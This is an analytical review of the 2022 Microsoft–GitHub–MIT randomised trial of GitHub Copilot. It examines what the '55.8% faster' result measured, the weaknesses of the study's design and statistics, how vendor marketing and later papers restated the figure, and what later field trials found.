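# The 2022 GitHub Copilot experiment and its "55.8% faster" result

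## What did the experiment do, and what did it find?

In May and June 2022, researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT ran a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They hired 95 freelance programmers, assigned 45 of them to work with Copilot, and timed how long everyone took to write a small web server in JavaScript. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) described the Copilot group as "55.8% faster". This figure, usually rounded to 55%, is the most-repeated productivity number in the literature that *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, draws on.

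The study was a fixed-task trial, an experiment in which every participant does the same task, chosen by the researchers. Peng and colleagues chose this design because programmers' productivity is hard to measure. In ordinary work, one person may be hunting for a bug while another designs a new feature, and it is hard to say who got more done. Most earlier evidence on Copilot came from asking its users. In early 2022, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues matched about 2,000 survey responses to usage records in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, but they studied how productive people felt. They also pointed to an earlier trial of a different code-writing plugin, which had found no statistically significant gain in completion time, possibly because the sample was small. As far as Peng and colleagues knew, theirs was the first controlled experiment on the productivity of AI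 tools in professional software development.

### Copilot in mid-2022

In June 2021, GitHub, whose website hosts a large share of the world's public code, released a code editor extension called Copilot as a limited technical preview (GitHub, 2021). As the programmer typed, Copilot suggested the rest of a line or a whole function (a named block of code that does one job), and the programmer could accept the suggestion or keep typing. GitHub said the preview worked especially well for five languages, including JavaScript.

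According to Ziegler and colleagues, the Copilot extension used rules to decide when to request a suggestion. It then sent a prompt drawn from the code in the editor to a language model on remote servers, and used further rules to decide how much of the reply to show. Users accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw, or more than 31 accepted suggestions per user per day.

Copilot used OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a research version of Codex on 164 short Python problems, each with automatic tests. It solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each. Copilot ran on a separate production version, so these scores are only a rough guide to its performance. Still, they suggest how much work was left to the programmer, who had to judge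 each suggestion and fix any that failed.

The experiment tested Copilot as an autocomplete tool and ended on 20 June 2022. A day later, GitHub put Copilot on general sale at $10 a month, after more than 1.2 million developers had joined the preview (GitHub, 2022). In today's Copilot app, a user instead states a goal, and Copilot runs as many AI agents as the work needs and returns results such as pull requests, which are sets of code changes for a person to review (GitHub, 2026).

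Three of the four authors worked for companies with an interest in Copilot. Eirini Kalliamvakou and Peter Cihon worked at GitHub, and Sida Peng worked at Microsoft Research. Microsoft owns GitHub (Visual Studio Magazine, *A Year In, GitHub Measures AI-Based Copilot's Productivity Boost*, 2022). TechWell, a conference organiser, lists Peng in Microsoft's Office of the Chief Economist, which GitHub credits as its partner in the experiment. The fourth author, Mert Demirer, was at MIT's Sloan School of Management.

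### Recruitment, pay and the two groups

The researchers advertised for experienced JavaScript engineers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The advert named Copilot and said the task would be done "with or without the AI help", so people in both groups could know which product was under study. Peng and colleagues write that the experiment began on 15 May, though their note to the advert dates the posting from 25 May.

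The researchers sent 166 offers, and 95 people accepted. After signing a contract, each person was randomly assigned to the treated group (45 people), which got Copilot, or the control group (50 people), which did not. Because assignment was random, differences in skill or motivation should roughly balance out, so a gap in average times that is too large to be luck suggests that Copilot caused it.

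Most participants who finished were between 25 and 34 and lived in India or Pakistan. They had six years of coding experience on average and reported coding for nine hours a day. Their median yearly income was between $10,000 and $19,000. They represent only part of the profession, which affects how widely the result applies.

Pay depended on speed. A programmer who finished within 30 minutes earned $160, and the amount then fell in steps:

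| Time to finish | Payment |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 minutes | $160 |
| 31–60 minutes | $120 |
| 61–90 minutes | $80 |
| 91–120 minutes | $50 |
| 121–150 minutes | $30 |
| Over 150 minutes | $20 |

The advert gave the maximum expected time as around one hour, but both groups took longer on average. A programmer who finished in the treated group's average time would have earned $80, compared with $20 for the control group's average time. Pay did not fall any further after 150 minutes.

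The treated group watched a one-minute introductory video and received installation instructions by email. Usage records showed that all but five set up Copilot and accepted some of its suggestions. Those five never completed the sign-up and began the task without Copilot. Peng and colleagues do not say whether the analysis kept them in the treated group. If it did, that would tend to make the tool look slightly less useful than it was.

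Only the treated group could use Copilot, but both groups could use anything else, including web search and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding Copilot to a programmer's usual resources. Those did not yet include ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022.

### The task and the clock

HTTP is the set of rules by which a web browser asks for a page and a server answers. The instructions were to write a "toy HTTP server engine", which did not have to handle network traffic. The program took a request as a line of text and returned the right response, also as text. If the request was for a page called index.html, the program had to look in a particular folder and return the file's contents, their length and the status code 200, which means success. It had to return 404 if the file was missing, 400 if the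 request was malformed, and 405 for any request other than a plain "get this file". It had to read the extra header lines that accompany a request but did not have to check them.

The researchers gave each participant a private copy of a project with skeleton code through GitHub Classroom, a service teachers use to set and mark coding assignments. The instructions were in a long comment in the main code file. Copilot built its prompts from the code in the editor, so the instructions could influence its suggestions.

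The project also included twelve automatic tests, which participants could read but not change. The clock started when GitHub created the participant's copy of the project. Each time the participant uploaded a commit (a saved code change), GitHub Classroom ran the tests and recorded the time. Participants could upload as often as they liked, and the clock stopped at the first commit that passed all twelve tests. The recorded time included any breaks. The tests were the only check on the code, and Peng and colleagues note that they did not study its quality.

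### The results

Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and the closing survey. Because the groups had started at different sizes, their success rates differed. GitHub's blog post on the experiment, *Research*, reported 78% with Copilot and 70% without it. The difference was not statistically significant. Peng and colleagues estimated it at 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 points in the control group's favour to 25 points in Copilot's. (The method used to calculate a 95% confidence interval produces a range that contains the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments.) Copilot could therefore have helped more people finish, made no difference, or slightly reduced the share who finished.

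The result for time was much clearer. Participants who finished the task took an average of 71.17 minutes in the treated group and 160.89 minutes in the control group. If Copilot had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 17 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0017). The confidence interval for the reduction in completion time ran from 21% to 89%. Applied to the control group's average, those reductions would give completion times of about 127 and 18 minutes. The experiment therefore gave strong evidence that Copilot saved time on this task, but only a rough idea of how much.

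Four people, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes. These long times raise the control group's average, but Peng and colleagues report that the result holds without them. The averages leave out the 25 people who did not finish, 10 from the treated group and 15 from the control group. Peng and colleagues also looked at whether some kinds of programmer gained more than others. They reported larger benefits for less experienced programmers, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the main result.

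### What "55.8% faster" means

The headline figure is a time saving. The treated group needed 55.8% fewer minutes than the control group (1 − 71.17/160.89 = 0.558). In everyday speech, "55.8% faster" could equally mean working at 1.558 times the speed, but at that speed the treated group would have needed 103 minutes instead of 71.

The 55.8% figure is the reduction in completion time, and the increase in speed was larger. Dividing the control group's 160.89 minutes by the treated group's 71.17 gives 2.26, so the treated group worked 2.26 times as fast and completed about 126% more tasks per hour. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023), in *AI Vastly Improves Productivity for Business Users and Reduces Skill Gaps*, applies the same figures to a 40-hour week, in which a programmer could do 14.9 such tasks without Copilot and 33.7 with it. In general, if *s* is the time saving written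 as a fraction, speed is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*).

| Time saving | Speed compared with control | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (lower end of the interval) | 1.27 times | 27% |
| 35% | 1.54 times | 54% |
| 55.8% (the main result) | 2.26 times | 126% |
| 89% (upper end of the interval) | 9.1 times | about 810% |

Measured as time saved, the interval extends about equally far on either side of 55.8%. Converted to speed, it runs from about 1.27 to 9.1 times as fast as working without Copilot, and the main result, 126% faster, is near the low end. The 126% figure is best read with that wide range in mind.

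Peng and colleagues correctly report the main result as a 55.8% reduction in completion time, but elsewhere they call it a 55.8% "increase in productivity". In the usual sense of output per hour, the increase would be 126%. The error matters when they discuss the wider economy. They note that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned $464.8 billion in 2021, and say that a 55.8% productivity increase across that workforce would mean significant cost savings, but they don't give an amount. A 55.8% rise in output per hour would let the same work get done in 36% fewer hours, worth about $166 billion of those wages, whereas a 55.8% time saving would be worth about $259 billion. Both figures are simple arithmetic rather than forecasts, since one small task cannot represent a whole occupation.

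### What the participants thought

The unit also matters in the closing survey, where the researchers asked participants to estimate the gain. Treated participants estimated how much faster Copilot had made them. Control participants, who had not used Copilot in the experiment, watched a one-minute demonstration and guessed how much it would have helped. Both groups' estimates averaged 35%.

Peng and colleagues compared participants' 35% estimate with their own 55.8% "increase" and concluded that participants had underestimated the benefit. Whether the two numbers are comparable depends on how participants understood the question, which the paper describes once as being about finishing faster and once as being about a percentage gain in productivity. Nielsen reads the 35% as time saved, which makes the comparison 35% against 55.8%, or 54% against 126% in output per hour. If participants meant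 output instead, the comparison is 35% against 126%, and they underestimated the benefit by more.

The participants' average guess of 35% is below the measured average of 55.8%, whether they meant a 35% time saving or a 35% rise in output, which corresponds to a 26% time saving. But both 35% and 26% lie within the interval of 21% to 89%, so the participants may have been about right. The 35 answers from the control group were also only predictions based on a short video. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, still repeats the claim that participants underestimated the benefit, without qualification.

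Survey participants also gave the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about Copilot's release. The treated group averaged $27.25 and the control group $16.91, a statistically significant difference that Peng and colleagues take as indirect evidence that the treated group had benefited. Both averages are well above the $10 that GitHub later charged, but asking for a notification doesn't commit anyone to buying, and Peng and colleagues treat the answers only as an upper limit on what people would pay.

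## How much weight can the 55.8% figure bear?

The experiment's main strengths are random assignment, a single task for everyone, and automatic timing and testing. Random assignment meant that enthusiasts could not choose to be in the Copilot group, as they might in a comparison of Copilot's ordinary users with everyone else. Automatic timing and testing meant that nobody had to judge the code or remember how long they had worked. The result is therefore good evidence that Copilot shortened this task for these people, but the amount of time saved and its relevance to other work are much less certain.

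### The people missing from the averages

The averages exclude 10 people (22%) from the treated group and 15 people (30%) from the control group. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the finishers may not be, because having Copilot could affect who finishes.

The resulting bias could make the 55.8% figure too low or too high. If the people who gave up were mostly slow, the control group lost more of its slow members, so its average time is too low and the true saving is larger than 55.8%. But the control participants who left may have been capable freelancers who saw their pay falling and moved on to better work, while the treated participants who left may have been stuck on faulty suggestions. In that case, the control average excludes some fast times, the treated average excludes some slow ones, and the true saving is smaller than 55.8%.

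Invented completion times for the missing participants illustrate how much the 55.8% figure could change. If the ten missing treated participants would each have needed 300 minutes, and the missing control participants would have matched their group's average, the saving falls to 24%. If the missing control participants would each have needed 300 minutes, and the missing treated participants would have matched their group's average, it rises to 65%. If everyone missing would have needed 300 minutes, it is 40%. Peng and colleagues report no check of this kind.

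The five treated participants who began without Copilot add further uncertainty. If all five finished without ever installing it and worked at the control group's average pace, the other 30 treated finishers averaged 56 minutes, 65% less than the control group. But the five may be among the ten treated participants who did not finish, in which case they had no effect on the average.

### The four slowest times

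Peng and colleagues give no new figure for the time saving without the four control participants who took more than 300 minutes. A ceiling for it follows from the published averages:

- The 35 control finishers took 35 × 160.89 = 5,631 minutes in total.
- The four slowest took more than 4 × 300 = 1,200 of those minutes.
- The other 31 therefore took less than 4,431 minutes, or under 143 minutes each on average.
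- Against the treated group's 71.17 minutes, the time saving is at most about 50%.

The saving would be lower still if the four times were far above 300 minutes. If they averaged 400 minutes, for example, it would be 45%.

Some participants' long times may partly reflect how the experiment measured time and set pay. The recorded times included breaks, and pay stayed at $20 after 150 minutes, so someone past that point lost no money by stopping for dinner or going to bed. The control group's average was over 150 minutes, so this problem was more likely to affect that group's times.

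Still, 50% isn't a corrected result. Copilot may help partly by keeping people from getting badly stuck, and dropping the slowest control participants would then remove some of the real effect. The calculation mainly shows that the average is sensitive to a few participants, since four people out of 70 account for more than five percentage points of the saving.

### Did novices gain the most?

Peng and colleagues report that Copilot helped most for less experienced programmers, those who coded for more hours a day, and "older programmers". Their method turns each finisher's time into a very rough estimate of Copilot's effect. It multiplies the time by about 2 for people in the treated group and by about −2 for people in the control group, so that the average of all the estimates is close to the difference between the groups. A regression then relates these estimates to eight characteristics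 together, including experience, income and education. With only 70 people, the regression's results are very noisy.

The estimated time saving shrank by about 8 minutes with each extra year of experience. The p-value is 0.063, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold, and the 95% confidence interval for this decrease runs from slightly below zero to about 17 minutes. The data are therefore compatible with either a large advantage for novices or no advantage.

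The results for daily coding hours (p = 0.017) and age (p = 0.030) pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But if none of the eight characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance about a third of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006, and none of the eight results passes that.

The word "older" is also imprecise, because the regression compares people aged 25 to 44 with everyone else, grouping participants under 25 with any over 44. It cannot show that Copilot is especially useful late in a career. Peng and colleagues nevertheless suggest that benefits for novices and "programmers of older age" could help people move into software jobs, if later studies confirm the pattern.

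### A small and familiar task

In its 2022 post, GitHub said that it had designed its tests around typical tasks from a developer's day. But in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) call the experiment's task unrepresentative of most software development. They add that it probably resembles a large amount of the model's training data, which could give the AI an unfair advantage over humans. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and later ran its own trial of AI tools on real software projects.

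The first objection is strong. Participants wrote new code in a small skeleton project, with no existing codebase to understand, no colleagues to consult and no reviewer to satisfy. The instructions fitted into one comment, and participants could use twelve visible tests to check whether they were done. In ordinary work, programmers often have to decide what the code should do, find where a change belongs, and work out how to check it. Copilot could save most of the typing on such a job but little of the total time.

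The second objection is plausible but harder to weigh. Simple web servers are a common exercise, and Copilot's model had learned from public code. The control group could look up similar examples online, but they had to find and adapt them. Copilot's help with familiar code is useful to anyone who needs such code, but it might not save as much time on a company's private systems or on a problem with few public examples.

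Peng and colleagues make some of these points themselves. They chose a standard task so they could measure precisely, and they contrast it with collaboration on large projects. They also say the benefits may vary between tasks and programming languages. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) distinguishes more generally between small, bounded tasks, which measure what a tool can do when it needs little context, and field trials, which measure productivity after accounting for the effort of checking the tool's output and fitting it into real work.

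### Speed without a measure of quality

Passing twelve tests shows that a program does what those tests check, but not that the code is secure, efficient or easy for someone else to change. Peng and colleagues note that Copilot could improve quality, by suggesting better code than the programmer would write, or reduce it, if the programmer pays less attention. In 2022 GitHub said it was looking into possible effects on quality in its existing data, but the paper published the next year did not examine them.

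In November 2024, GitHub published a separate trial of Copilot. It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to work with or without Copilot on part of a web server for restaurant reviews. The analysis used 202 valid submissions, 104 of them from the Copilot group. Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests. Reviewers who did not know which group had written the code also found slightly fewer problems in the Copilot group's work, with one "code error" per 18.2 lines, compared with one per 16.0 lines in the other group's.

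The term "code error" is misleading, because GitHub counted problems like unclear names, long lines and missing documentation, and excluded faults that stop a program from working. The average submission had 4.63 of these errors with Copilot and 5.35 without. Reviewers' ratings for readability, reliability, maintainability and concision were 2% to 4% higher with Copilot.

Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?* reported criticism of GitHub's code-quality study from Dan Cîmpianu, a Romania-based developer who acknowledged his bias against AI hype. He argued that the study's task was simple, repetitive and probably well covered by training data, much as METR argued about the 2022 task. He also objected that participants had reviewed one another's work and that there were too few reviews. GitHub says each of the 202 submissions had at least ten reviews, which would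 total at least 2,020, but it reports 1,293.

The finding on working code is more useful because it is based on automatic tests. It gives some reason to doubt that Copilot users simply trade correctness for speed. But GitHub reported no completion times for this trial, which also used a different task and version of Copilot, so the finding cannot establish how good the 2022 code was.

### The authors' commercial ties

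All four authors had ties to GitHub or Microsoft. Mert Demirer, the only author from MIT, had been a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research, according to his MIT Sloan faculty page. Sida Peng, the first author, also advised on the design and statistics of GitHub's 2024 trial.

Nothing published suggests that anyone manipulated the results, and the design made some kinds of influence difficult. Random assignment prevented the researchers from giving Copilot to the strongest programmers, the automatic tests applied the same standard to both groups, and the payment scale gave everyone the same reason to hurry.

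The researchers still chose the task. That choice may matter most, because an independent team might have picked a task that suited Copilot less well. They also decided how to handle people who did not finish and which subgroup results to emphasise. Researchers can limit this freedom by publishing their plan before seeing the data (preregistration), but the paper mentions no preregistration. Participants also knew whether they had Copilot. Those in the control group had answered an advert that named it, and some may have tried less hard once they knew they would not get it.

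The study has also had limited outside scrutiny. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) note in *Echoes of AI* that companies used it in marketing although it had not been published in a peer-reviewed venue.

### Other fixed-task trials

No direct replication appears to exist. Other teams have timed programmers on different set tasks, however, and their results are mostly smaller.

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) reports the trial closest in time to the GitHub experiment, and came out shortly before that experiment began. The 24 participants, all but one of them students, each did one short Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, an older autocomplete tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time. The tasks were to edit a data file, collect the links from a web page, or draw a chart. The average time was 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot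 and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Five people failed to finish within the 20-minute limit with Copilot and two with IntelliSense, which was also not a significant difference. In three of the five Copilot failures, incorrect suggestions had led to long bouts of debugging. Even so, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot.

The trial had so few people and such short tasks that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is better evidence that Copilot's mistakes can use up the time its suggestions save, and that people may like the tool whether or not it makes them faster.

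Google's trial is more informative, because the researchers started from the 2022 task and looked for one closer to their engineers' real work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 Google software engineers to add a message-logging service to existing code. The engineers had to edit ten files totalling 474 lines and update the tests, using Google's own development tools. Half worked with three of Google's AI features, including autocomplete and a tool that edits code in response to written instructions. Only three of the 96 did not finish, so dropout is much less of a problem than in the Copilot experiment.

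Engineers with AI took an average of 96 minutes, and the others took 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated a time saving of about 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% saving to a 3% loss, so this result is not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although a simpler comparison is (p = 0.038). Paradis and colleagues attribute the gap from the 2022 result mainly to the participants, since Upwork freelancers probably varied more in skill than Google engineers. Differences in the tools and the task may also have contributed. Google was also testing its own product, a risk that they acknowledge.

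Despite the difference between the two estimates, their intervals overlap for savings of between 21% and 40%. The Google trial does not support the claim about novices. Its estimated gains were larger for senior engineers, though the difference was far from significant (p = 0.706). They were also larger for people who code more each day, as in the 2022 experiment, but that difference was not significant either.

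Two other studies gave people existing code to work on. Borg and colleagues asked participants, nearly all professionals, to add a feature to a Java web application, and found a median time saving of 30.7% with AI. They treat this part as observational, so differences between the people who used AI and those who did not may explain some of the gap. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) found a saving of about 35%, but every student worked without Copilot first, so they had already had some practice when they used it.

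An AI tool may also save little time on a small, self-contained task. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short exercises with a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, that half averaged about 23 minutes and the others about 25. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). One possible reason is that some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant, as screen recordings showed.

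| Trial | Participants | Task | Time saving with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | 24, nearly all students | Short Python programs | About 10%, not significant |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, 70 finishers | New JavaScript server | 55.8% |
| ANZ Bank, as summarised by Borg and colleagues | About 100 | Python algorithm exercises | 42.3% |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | New service in existing code | About 21%, not significant after adjustment |
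| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Exercises with an unfamiliar library | About 8%, not significant |

These trials differ in too many ways for their average to mean much. But the 2022 saving is the largest in the table, and small trials with wide confidence intervals can easily overestimate an effect. Repeating the same server task with more people would show whether this one did, and by how much.

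## How did the figure spread, and how did its meaning change?

GitHub first published the result on 7 September 2022, five months before the preprint. Its post named the task and gave both groups' average times, the p-value and the confidence interval, so readers could work out from the two times that "55% faster" meant about 55% less time. But the wording was already slightly imprecise. The post cut 55.8% to 55% instead of rounding it to 56%, described the confidence interval for time saved as a range for the "percentage speed gain", and didn't mention that the averages covered only the 70 people who finished.

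### From a research post to a sales claim

On 7 December 2022, GitHub began selling Copilot for Business at $19 per user per month. In the announcement, GitHub (2022) wrote that its research had found Copilot "helps people code 55% faster". GitHub presented the number as a typical result, without mentioning the task, the two groups' completion times or the confidence interval.

The preprint, dated 13 February 2023, restated the experiment's details. A day later, GitHub opened Copilot for Business to organisations of every size. In the announcement, GitHub (2023) credited the tool with transforming productivity for more than a million people, "helping developers code up to 55% faster". This claim was based on an average from 35 Copilot users, who had used a less advanced model than the one GitHub was now introducing. TechRadar's *GitHub Copilot for business is here* dropped the "up to", reporting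 GitHub's claim that developers were "now creating programs 55% faster".

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the figure on the company's quarterly earnings call on 24 October 2023. Without naming a study or task, he told investors, "With GitHub Copilot, we're increasing developer productivity by up to 55%" (Microsoft, 2023).

GitHub repeated "up to 55% faster" on 13 May 2024, this time crediting "several lab studies". The claim opened a post about a different experiment, a randomised trial of Copilot among developers doing their ordinary work at the consultancy Accenture. That trial found 8.69% more pull requests with Copilot, and the post gave no completion times from it. DevClass's *GitHub research reports high Copilot satisfaction from enterprise devs* (2024) reported the 55% as a finding of the Accenture trial, so its readers would have thought that professionals had achieved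 the gain in their everyday jobs.

| Date | Source | Claim | Task named? | Interval given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2022 | GitHub | "55% faster" | Yes | Yes |
| 7 December 2022 | GitHub | "55% faster" | No | No |
| 13 February 2023 | Peng and colleagues | "55.8% faster" | Yes | Yes |
| 14 February 2023 | GitHub | "up to 55% faster" | No | No |
| 24 October 2023 | Microsoft | Productivity up "by up to 55%" | No | No |
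| 13 May 2024 | GitHub | "up to 55% faster" | No | No |

### From one web server to the whole economy

The preprint also stretched the result by applying 55.8% to the $464.8 billion that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned in 2021. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) quotes the official statistics behind this total, about 4.65 million people with average pay of $99,860. The category includes network administrators, support staff and statisticians, many of whom write little code.

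*Sea Change*, published in June 2023, makes a much larger projection of its own. Thomas Dohmke was then GitHub's chief executive, and his co-authors were at Keystone.AI, with Marco Iansiti also at Harvard Business School. They thank Sida Peng and Peter Cihon, two authors of the 2022 experiment, among those who helped with data, analysis and feedback. They describe the experiment accurately, including the task. But their estimate that AI tools could add $1.5 trillion to world GDP by 2030 uses a productivity gain of 30%, and they reach it as follows:

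- They project 45 million software developers in 2030.
- They say a 30% productivity gain would add the equivalent of 15 million more developers. (30% of 45 million is actually 13.5 million.)
- They value each extra developer at nearly $100,000 a year, using a forecast by the consultancy Korn Ferry that a shortage of 85.2 million skilled workers would cost the world $8.4 trillion.
- Multiplying 15 million by $100,000 gives $1.5 trillion.

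With 13.5 million developers, the same method gives about $1.3 trillion.

The 30% figure is a more serious problem. It is the share of Copilot's suggestions that users accepted, which Dohmke and colleagues calculated from the records of 934,533 users and treated as a measure of productivity. In support, they cite the earlier survey by Ziegler and colleagues, which found that people who accepted more suggestions also felt more productive. That correlation gives some reason to use acceptance as a rough sign that the tool is helping, but it doesn't show that accepting 30% of suggestions makes someone 30% more productive. The gain depends on how long the accepted suggestions are, how much time writing them by hand would have taken, and how much checking and fixing they need.

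Elsewhere, the paper describes the 30% as the share of developers' code that Copilot contributes, which is a different measure again. GitHub's announcement four months earlier had put that share at 46%. Dohmke and colleagues then call 30% possibly conservative, because other studies had found "impacts of 46% and 55%". The 46% in that quotation is a productivity gain reported from a trial at the Australian bank Westpac, and the 55% is the time saving from the 2022 experiment. Dohmke and colleagues therefore compare a share of suggestions with a productivity gain and a reduction in time as if all three measured the same thing.

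The same method would have given about $2.5 trillion if 55.8% had been used as the productivity gain, and about $5.7 trillion if the time saving had been correctly converted to 126% more output per hour. An experiment with one small web server can't support either projection, so using a lower number was sensible, but an acceptance rate was a poor replacement. The paper also states its conclusion more strongly in its opening list of findings than in the body. The body says the extra developers could add "as much as" $1.5 trillion, while the list says "over" $1.5 trillion and calls the estimates conservative.

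### How economists used it

Some economists reported the result more carefully. In March 2023, *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, named the task and where the programmers came from. It then quoted the preprint's passage on both average times, the confidence interval and the four very slow control participants. The passage also made clear that the averages covered only people who completed the task, which GitHub's original post had left out.

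In *Machines of mind*, a Brookings Institution essay, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) cited Eirini Kalliamvakou's 2022 work for GitHub as showing that software engineers could code "up to twice as fast" with Codex. They called this "a transformative effect". Their wording leaves out the web server task, but it describes the gain as a change in speed, so it is closer to the measured 2.26 times than "55% productivity" is.

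Baily and colleagues don't base their growth estimates on the Copilot result. As evidence that gains on specific tasks carry over to real workplaces, they cite a study of call centres, where productivity rose by 14%. To illustrate the effect on the whole economy, they suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive over a decade or two. Since those workers produce about 60% of economic value, total output would rise by 18%.

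They then consider faster innovation. If the workers behind productivity growth became 20% more productive, growth of 2% a year would become 2.4%, and it would rise further if AI also helped to improve AI. A reliable measure of how much AI speeds up programming would help to estimate that further rise, but they put no number on it, from Copilot or any other source. In this essay, they use the 2022 result as an early sign that AI can help with skilled work, and their forecasts would be the same without it.

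### From one task to coding in general

The experiment supports a claim about freelancers writing one small program with the 2022 version of Copilot. "Helps people code 55% faster" extends that claim to every language and every kind of programming, including finding bugs and changing old code. "Developer productivity" is broader still, because developers also spend time in meetings, reviewing colleagues' work and deciding what to build.

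If a developer spends two hours of an eight-hour day writing new code, and Copilot cuts that time by 55.8%, it saves about 67 minutes, or 14% of the day. If the developer used the saved time equally well, output would rise by about 16%. So even if the 2022 result held for all new code, the gain for the whole job would be much smaller. Nadella's statement would be true only if developers made a similar gain in everything else they do.

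Copilot also kept changing. By June 2023, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to Dohmke and colleagues. A better model might have saved more time on the same task, so the old figure could have been too low for the new product. In its later statements, GitHub did not indicate that the figure came from an earlier version.

### From time saved to productivity

The measured time saving amounts to 126% more output per hour, so calling it a 55% productivity gain understates the result. GitHub and Microsoft had nothing to gain from this change, which makes confusion a more likely explanation than exaggeration, especially as the preprint contains the same mistake.

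Nadella's "up to 55%" understates the gain on the web server task but may still greatly overstate the gain in a developer's ordinary week, so the understatement does not correct for the claim's wider scope. The conversion gives the size of the understatement, but measuring any overstatement requires evidence from real work.

### From an average to "up to"

GitHub changed its claim from "55% faster" in December 2022 to "up to 55% faster" in February 2023. The added caution was justified in one way. The experiment's task, writing a new, self-contained program with ready-made tests, is probably close to the best case for an autocomplete tool, so most work should benefit less.

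But the 55.8% was the difference between two averages, not a maximum, and the interval around it reached 89%. Some participants probably saved more than 55.8% and others less, but nobody can tell which, because each person did the task only once, either with Copilot or without it. To find an upper limit, researchers would have to test many kinds of task. The phrase "up to twice as fast" in the Brookings essay has the same flaw more visibly, because participants with Copilot were more than twice as fast on average.

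The phrase also makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, because "up to 55%" remains true if one developer saves 55% and a thousand others save nothing. GitHub's new wording no longer gave the typical saving, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to pay $19 a month for each of its developers.

### The figure in 2026

The figure was still widely used four years after the experiment. *Vibe Coding*, the August 2026 review that found it to be the most-repeated productivity figure in its corpus, notes that it came from "a single two-hour exercise" and argues that no study of a broader group or a harder task has matched it. The review's table of productivity claims lists the experiment twice, rating GitHub's 2022 post as low-reliability vendor material and the 2023 preprint as medium. The preprint deserves more trust because it explains the methods in far more detail, but both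 describe the same 95 people. A reader who missed the "same trial" label on the second row could mistake them for two studies agreeing on 55%.

Papers have also continued to confuse time with productivity. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi's *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, also from August 2026, still mentions the web server and JavaScript but reports a "55.8% productivity increase". Its introduction gives the productivity gains shown in controlled experiments as "26–56%". The lower number is a gain in output, from a set of field trials in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks, but the upper number is time saved. With both expressed as output, the range would be 26% to 126%.

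*Vibe Coding* makes a similar comparison when it says those field trials "roughly halved" the 55% figure, but the drop from the web server task to ordinary work was much steeper. If working hours stayed the same, 26% more tasks means about 21% less time per task, which is little more than a third of the experiment's 55.8% time saving. Measured as extra output, the field trials' 26% is about a fifth of the experiment's 126%.

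## What have later studies of real software work found?

The trials behind the 26% figure are the nearest thing to a follow-up of the 2022 experiment. Sida Peng and Mert Demirer worked on both, and both tested Copilot as an autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025; published in Management Science in 2026) combined results from Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In these field trials, participants did their ordinary work and only access to Copilot was assigned at random, so researchers could not pick a task that happened to suit the tool.

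### Three company trials of Copilot

The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt Copilot, then shared the data. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors (10.3 percentage points for the combined estimate).

| Company | Trial period | Developers | Extra pull requests among users | 95% confidence interval |
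|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | 27.38% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | 17.94% | −19% to 55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | 54.03% | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 | 26.08% | 6% to 46% |

(The company totals add up to 5,120, slightly more than the 4,867 that Cui and colleagues give for the combined analysis.)

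Only the Microsoft estimate is statistically significant on its own. The combined figure of 26% gives more weight to more precise estimates, and the Microsoft estimate gets about 64% of the weight. The 26% therefore mostly reflects Microsoft's own developers using a Microsoft product.

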